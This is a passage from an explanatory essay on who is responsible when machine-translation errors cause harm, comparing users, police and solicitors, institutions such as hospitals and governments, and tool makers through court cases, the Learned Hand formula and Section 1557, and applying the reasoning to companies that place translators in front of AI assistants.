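Responsibility could fall on the user, on the professional who relied on the text, on the organisation that chose the tool, or on the tool's maker. It helps to compare what each of the people who relied on a translation could have done:

| Case | Who relied on the translation | Check that was possible | Who bore the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AA v SOSHD* | AA's solicitors, who filed the letter | Reading it to the end and comparing it with the Arabic | AA, whose evidence came under question |
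| *Cruz-Zamora* | The trooper | Calling an interpreter | The driver, then the prosecution |
| *Carmenates* | The trooper | Using the Spanish consent form in the car | The driver, then the prosecution |
| Facebook post | The police | Asking someone who read Arabic | The man they arrested |

There is little reason to blame the user in most of these examples. YR bears some responsibility for the letter because he chose ChatGPT, had the Arabic original and could ask someone who read both languages. Cruz-Zamora didn't choose the tool and could only say that he was confused, which he did repeatedly. The construction worker had no part in the translation.

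The cases best support holding the professional responsible. This requires an officer to recognise that a search or an arrest needs a better source than an unchecked translation, but not to detect a silent error in a language he can't read. The Kansas court applied this reasoning when it distinguished questions about a destination from consent to a search. OpenAI's advice on when voice agents should confirm an action makes a similar distinction.

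In 1947, Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula in American negligence law for deciding when people should take a precaution. It is much like the cost rule for asking questions, but it leaves open who pays. Suppose calling an interpreter costs the police 1 unit and spares the driver an expected harm of 5. The call is worth making, but the police have little reason to make it if the driver bears the harm.

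Excluding the evidence moves some of that harm back to the police, but only when they find something and prosecute. The rule doesn't help a driver whose trunk is empty, and it didn't help the man arrested over his greeting, because he was never in court.

Professionals also need their organisation to make the check possible. Wolting's department had no policy against using Google Translate, and he didn't know that a live interpreter was available. Blaming him alone would leave the next trooper in the same position. Section 1557 instead puts the duty on the hospital or other covered body. The National Health Law Program (2024) notes that the law also covers unintentional discrimination, so a hospital probably couldn't defend itself by showing it didn't know the translation was wrong. Canada places duties on both institutions and their employees, which is reasonable as long as the employees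 can get a translator's help.

None of these cases establishes that a tool's maker is legally liable. Google wasn't a party to the Kansas case, and Facebook's apology is not a ruling. Makers still have a responsibility that nobody else can fulfil, because they can correct an error for every user, and can show the original text or warn that a word has several meanings. The argument for holding a maker responsible is strongest for Facebook, which made the translator and applied it to a post whose author hadn't asked for a translation. Canada's government is in a similar position because it built GCtranslate and told its own departments to use it.

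For an AI assistant, the closest equivalent to the hospital or the police force is the company that puts a translator or recogniser in front of the model. The company chooses the program, can keep the user's original words and can require confirmation before a risky action. The Kenyan farmer who never sees the English version of her question can do none of this, so the company should answer for most errors in that version. Someone who translates a request with an app they chose themselves and pastes the result into a chatbot is more like YR. The chatbot's developer may be unable to tell that the request was translated, and its main duty is then to make sure the assistant confirms any action that could do serious harm.
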